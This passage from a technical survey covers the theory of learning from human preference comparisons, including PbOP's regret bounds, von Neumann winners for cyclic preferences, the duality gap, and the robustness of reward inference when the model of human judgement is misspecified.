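The algorithm PbOP in *Human-in-the-loop* learns the probability M(τ₁, τ₂) that people prefer trajectory τ₁ to τ₂, without using a score. It assumes that M belongs to a known class of functions satisfying M(τ₁, τ₂) + M(τ₂, τ₁) = 1. The eluder dimension is defined as before, but with pairs of trajectories in place of state-action pairs.

PbOP fits M to the answers by least squares and keeps every function in the class that fits nearly as well. The largest disagreement among these functions about a pair of trajectories measures its uncertainty. Like LPbRL, the learner then discards clearly beaten policies and plays the most uncertain remaining pair. After T rounds, its regret is at most of order

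√( H·d_P·c_P·T ) + √( d_M·c_M·T )

up to logarithms. Here d_P and d_M are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and c_P and c_M are the logarithms of their covering numbers. If both classes are linear, the bound is within a factor of about √H of the best possible.

The learner still needs strong assumptions about the class. If two actions are available at each of ten steps and transitions are deterministic, there are 1,024 trajectories from one start and 523,776 pairs. With no restriction on M, the learner can't infer anything about one pair from an answer about another, so the eluder dimension is on the order of the number of pairs. The logistic model with d features is a special case. Its eluder dimension is of order d·(κ/4)², up to a logarithm, so the bound still depends on κ even though the algorithm doesn't use the score. For κ = 22,000, (κ/4)² is about 30 million.

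Without a score, "best policy" also needs a new definition. *Human-in-the-loop* defines it as a policy π* that beats every other policy with probability at least one half. Regret is the amount by which π*'s probability of beating a played policy exceeds one half, summed over both policies played in every round.

### A cycle of three policies

Suppose a cleaning robot has three policies, A, B and C, each of which always produces the same trajectory. Ten people compare the results. From best to worst, four rank them A, B, C; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them B, C, A. Each person is consistent. The table below gives the probability that the policy in the row beats the policy in the column when a randomly chosen person compares the two.

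| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

Preferences can form a cycle in which policy A usually beats policy B, B usually beats policy C, and C usually beats A. No policy is then best, and no scores can reproduce these preferences, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. A learner that fits the logistic model to equal numbers of each comparison gives A the highest score, since A wins most often overall. It therefore chooses A, even though A loses to C 60% of the time.

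A policy that chooses at random can do better. Suppose it plays A and B with probability 1/5 each and C with probability 3/5, drawing once per episode. Against A it wins with probability 1/5 × 0.5 + 1/5 × 0.2 + 3/5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 against B and C, so nothing beats this mixture more than half the time.

Such a policy is a von Neumann winner, and one always exists, as *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* explains. The paper points out that the assumption in *Human-in-the-loop* that π* exists therefore always holds, since π* can be random. It also cites experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which individual people had intransitive preferences, so cycles can occur within one person's preferences as well as when pooling people who disagree.

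The cycle also shows that low regret, as *Human-in-the-loop* defines it, doesn't mean a learner's policies are hard to beat. The paper doesn't discuss this weakness. The mixture beats A exactly half the time, so a learner that always plays A has zero regret, even though C beats A. PbOP's test for discarding policies does exclude A once there is enough data to show that C beats it.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* uses a stricter measure, the duality gap. For a single policy, the gap is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's winning probability exceeds one half. The gap is 0.2 for A and 0 for the mixture.

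### Finding the winner as a game

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* finds a von Neumann winner by turning the problem into a two-player game. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment and sees only that copy. At the end, a person compares the two trajectories, and each player's payoff is the probability that its own trajectory is preferred. The paper shows that both players' policies are von Neumann winners in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

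The game is easiest to solve if people judge only the final state, for example how clean a kitchen is at the end. Each player can then run an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, in which an opponent may change the reward before every episode. If the person prefers the first result, the first player receives a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. In a tabular task, the number of rounds needed for a duality gap of at most ε is of order

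|𝒮|²·|𝒜|·H³ / ε²

up to logarithms, with one judgement per round. For 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this comes to 160 million. The algorithm is efficient to compute and the bound contains no κ. In linear MDPs, the bound grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128.

When preferences depend on whole trajectories, the paper adapts OMLE, the optimistic model-based method behind P-OMLE. The number of judgements it needs includes a term of order d_M·log(number of candidate preference functions)/ε² and another for learning the transitions. This version is for people who judge by regret, because one generally can't tell from a final state whether the decisions that led to it were good.

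The paper did not settle whether a single learner could find the winner with standard reinforcement learning. SPO, the algorithm in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), finds it with one learner through self-play. It samples several trajectories from one policy and rewards each by how many of the others it beats. SPO learns faster when a reward function explains the preferences.

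### Winning comparisons without collecting more reward

When transitions are random, the policy that wins most comparisons may collect less reward than another policy, as in the lottery example. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* states that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if people judge by a score and transitions are deterministic.

In the version with a prize of 9, the risky action loses 0.5 on average. Under partial return, a win beats "safe" with probability 0.99988 and a loss beats it with probability 0.00005, so the risky action wins 49.996% of comparisons. "Safe" is the von Neumann winner, but the duality gap of the risky action is only about 0.00008, so a guarantee with ε = 0.01 allows the learner to choose the risky action every time.

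A small change to the gamble makes the von Neumann winner the wrong policy for maximizing reward. Suppose the gamble pays 9 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It loses 2.6 on average but still wins 60% of comparisons with "safe". The von Neumann winner therefore always gambles, and more data only brings the learner closer to that policy. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees a policy that people prefer more often, not one that collects more reward.

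Regret removes this problem. The following argument is a derivation, not a published result. An optimal policy always has zero segment regret, the lowest possible, so it beats or ties every other policy, even with random transitions. Any policy that ties with it must also be optimal. In the last lottery, people who judge by regret prefer "safe" to the gamble with probability σ(2.6) ≈ 0.93, whether the gamble wins or loses.

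The size of the loss carries over too. Let D_max be the largest possible segment regret of an episode. Above zero, the logistic curve lies above the straight line from 0.5 at zero to σ(D_max) at D_max. Averaging over the trajectories of a policy π gives

lost reward ≤ [ D_max / (σ(D_max) − ½) ] · [ P(π* beats π) − ½ ]

where π* is an optimal policy. For D_max = 10, the first factor is about 20, whereas κ is 22,000. A duality gap of at most ε makes the second factor at most ε/2, so the policy loses at most about 10ε. The conversion itself grows only in proportion to D_max, although κ can still enter through the eluder dimension d_M when the learner searches for the winner.

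If a project's labellers tend to judge by regret, a guarantee for general preferences thus also gives a bound on reward. If the project expects them to judge by partial return, the guarantee gives that bound only in deterministic tasks with a common start.

### How much misfit a guarantee tolerates

Most of the theorems so far assume realizability. People's preferences will never satisfy this assumption exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small loss.

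The published results are mixed. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* proves that even complete knowledge of the preference probabilities may not determine the best policy if the link function is unknown. Its example has three outcomes, which people prefer to each other with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903. Two link functions fit these numbers perfectly, with different scores:

| | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome | Average of the gamble |
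|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| Other link | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

The gamble gives the best outcome with probability 0.61 and the worst with probability 0.39, and the alternative gives the middle outcome for certain. The gamble is the wrong choice under the first link and the right one under the second. (The printed proof has the two probabilities swapped, which makes the gamble the worse choice under both.) The wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one here, but in the earlier lottery example, where answers are wrong 10% of the time, it can be arbitrarily worse.

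The same paper's robustness result concerns errors in the rewards that an algorithm receives. A tabular algorithm tolerates errors of order ε/H in every reward. Any other algorithm that needs C episodes can be made to tolerate errors of 1/C, which is only one millionth for an algorithm that needs a million episodes. The learner replaces each reward with a random value, either 2H or −2H, whose average equals that reward. A small error then barely changes the probability of each value, and over C episodes these changes make failure at most about three times as likely.

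It takes another step to apply this to people. Suppose their true preference probabilities differ from the model's by up to η. The preference-to-reward interface converts probabilities into scores, which can turn this into a score error of κη. It discards a candidate reward once the squared errors on the n items that people judged exceed g(ε)²/16, where g(ε) is the error the underlying algorithm tolerates. Ignoring sampling noise, the true reward is certain to survive only if

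η ≤ g(ε) / (4κ√n)

For 80 state-action pairs, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and κ = 5.1, taking g(ε) = ε/H gives a tolerated error of about 0.00005. This figure is derived from the algorithm's settings, and a larger error need not cause a bad policy. But partial return and regret give probabilities of a win against "safe" that differ by 0.38, which is too large a difference for this kind of robustness to cover.

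*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves two theorems about inferring a reward from demonstrations, where a person performs the task. Neither covers comparisons between attempts. The first shows that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The second shows that, under further assumptions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. In experiments with several kinds of human bias, the reward error fell as the model improved.

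Marklund and Van Roy examine comparisons between segments when the learner assumes the wrong score altogether. The table shows whether unlimited data lead to a reward that ranks policies as the person would. The entries for people who judge by regret assume that the learner knows the true transitions.

| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
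|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption here because it includes partial return as the case V = 0 and can represent regret by using A* as the reward. Assuming the wrong model can cause severe errors. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another 0.5, but clips of the first end in a state with a forecast of 1, and clips of the second in a state with a forecast of −1. People then prefer the worse action with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. If such pairs are common in the data, a learner that assumes partial return ranks the two actions in the wrong order.

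This safety adds one unknown per state and, so far, comes without a sample bound. For complete episodes, there is no reason to accept these drawbacks, because the forecast disappears.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested SPO with some answers flipped at random and found that learning a reward model first helped considerably in some cases. It helped little when the answers were always correct. A team with noisy labellers may therefore do better with an imperfect reward model than with none.

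The von Neumann winner, by contrast, is robust to small departures. If two preference functions differ by at most η for every pair of trajectories, a policy with a duality gap of ε under one has a gap of at most ε + 2η under the other, because each of the two probabilities in the gap changes by at most η. This bound does not involve κ and, combined with the conversion for regret, covers people who follow the regret model only approximately. With D_max = 10, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the learned policy loses at most about 0.3 units of reward, provided the learner's class contains people's actual preferences.
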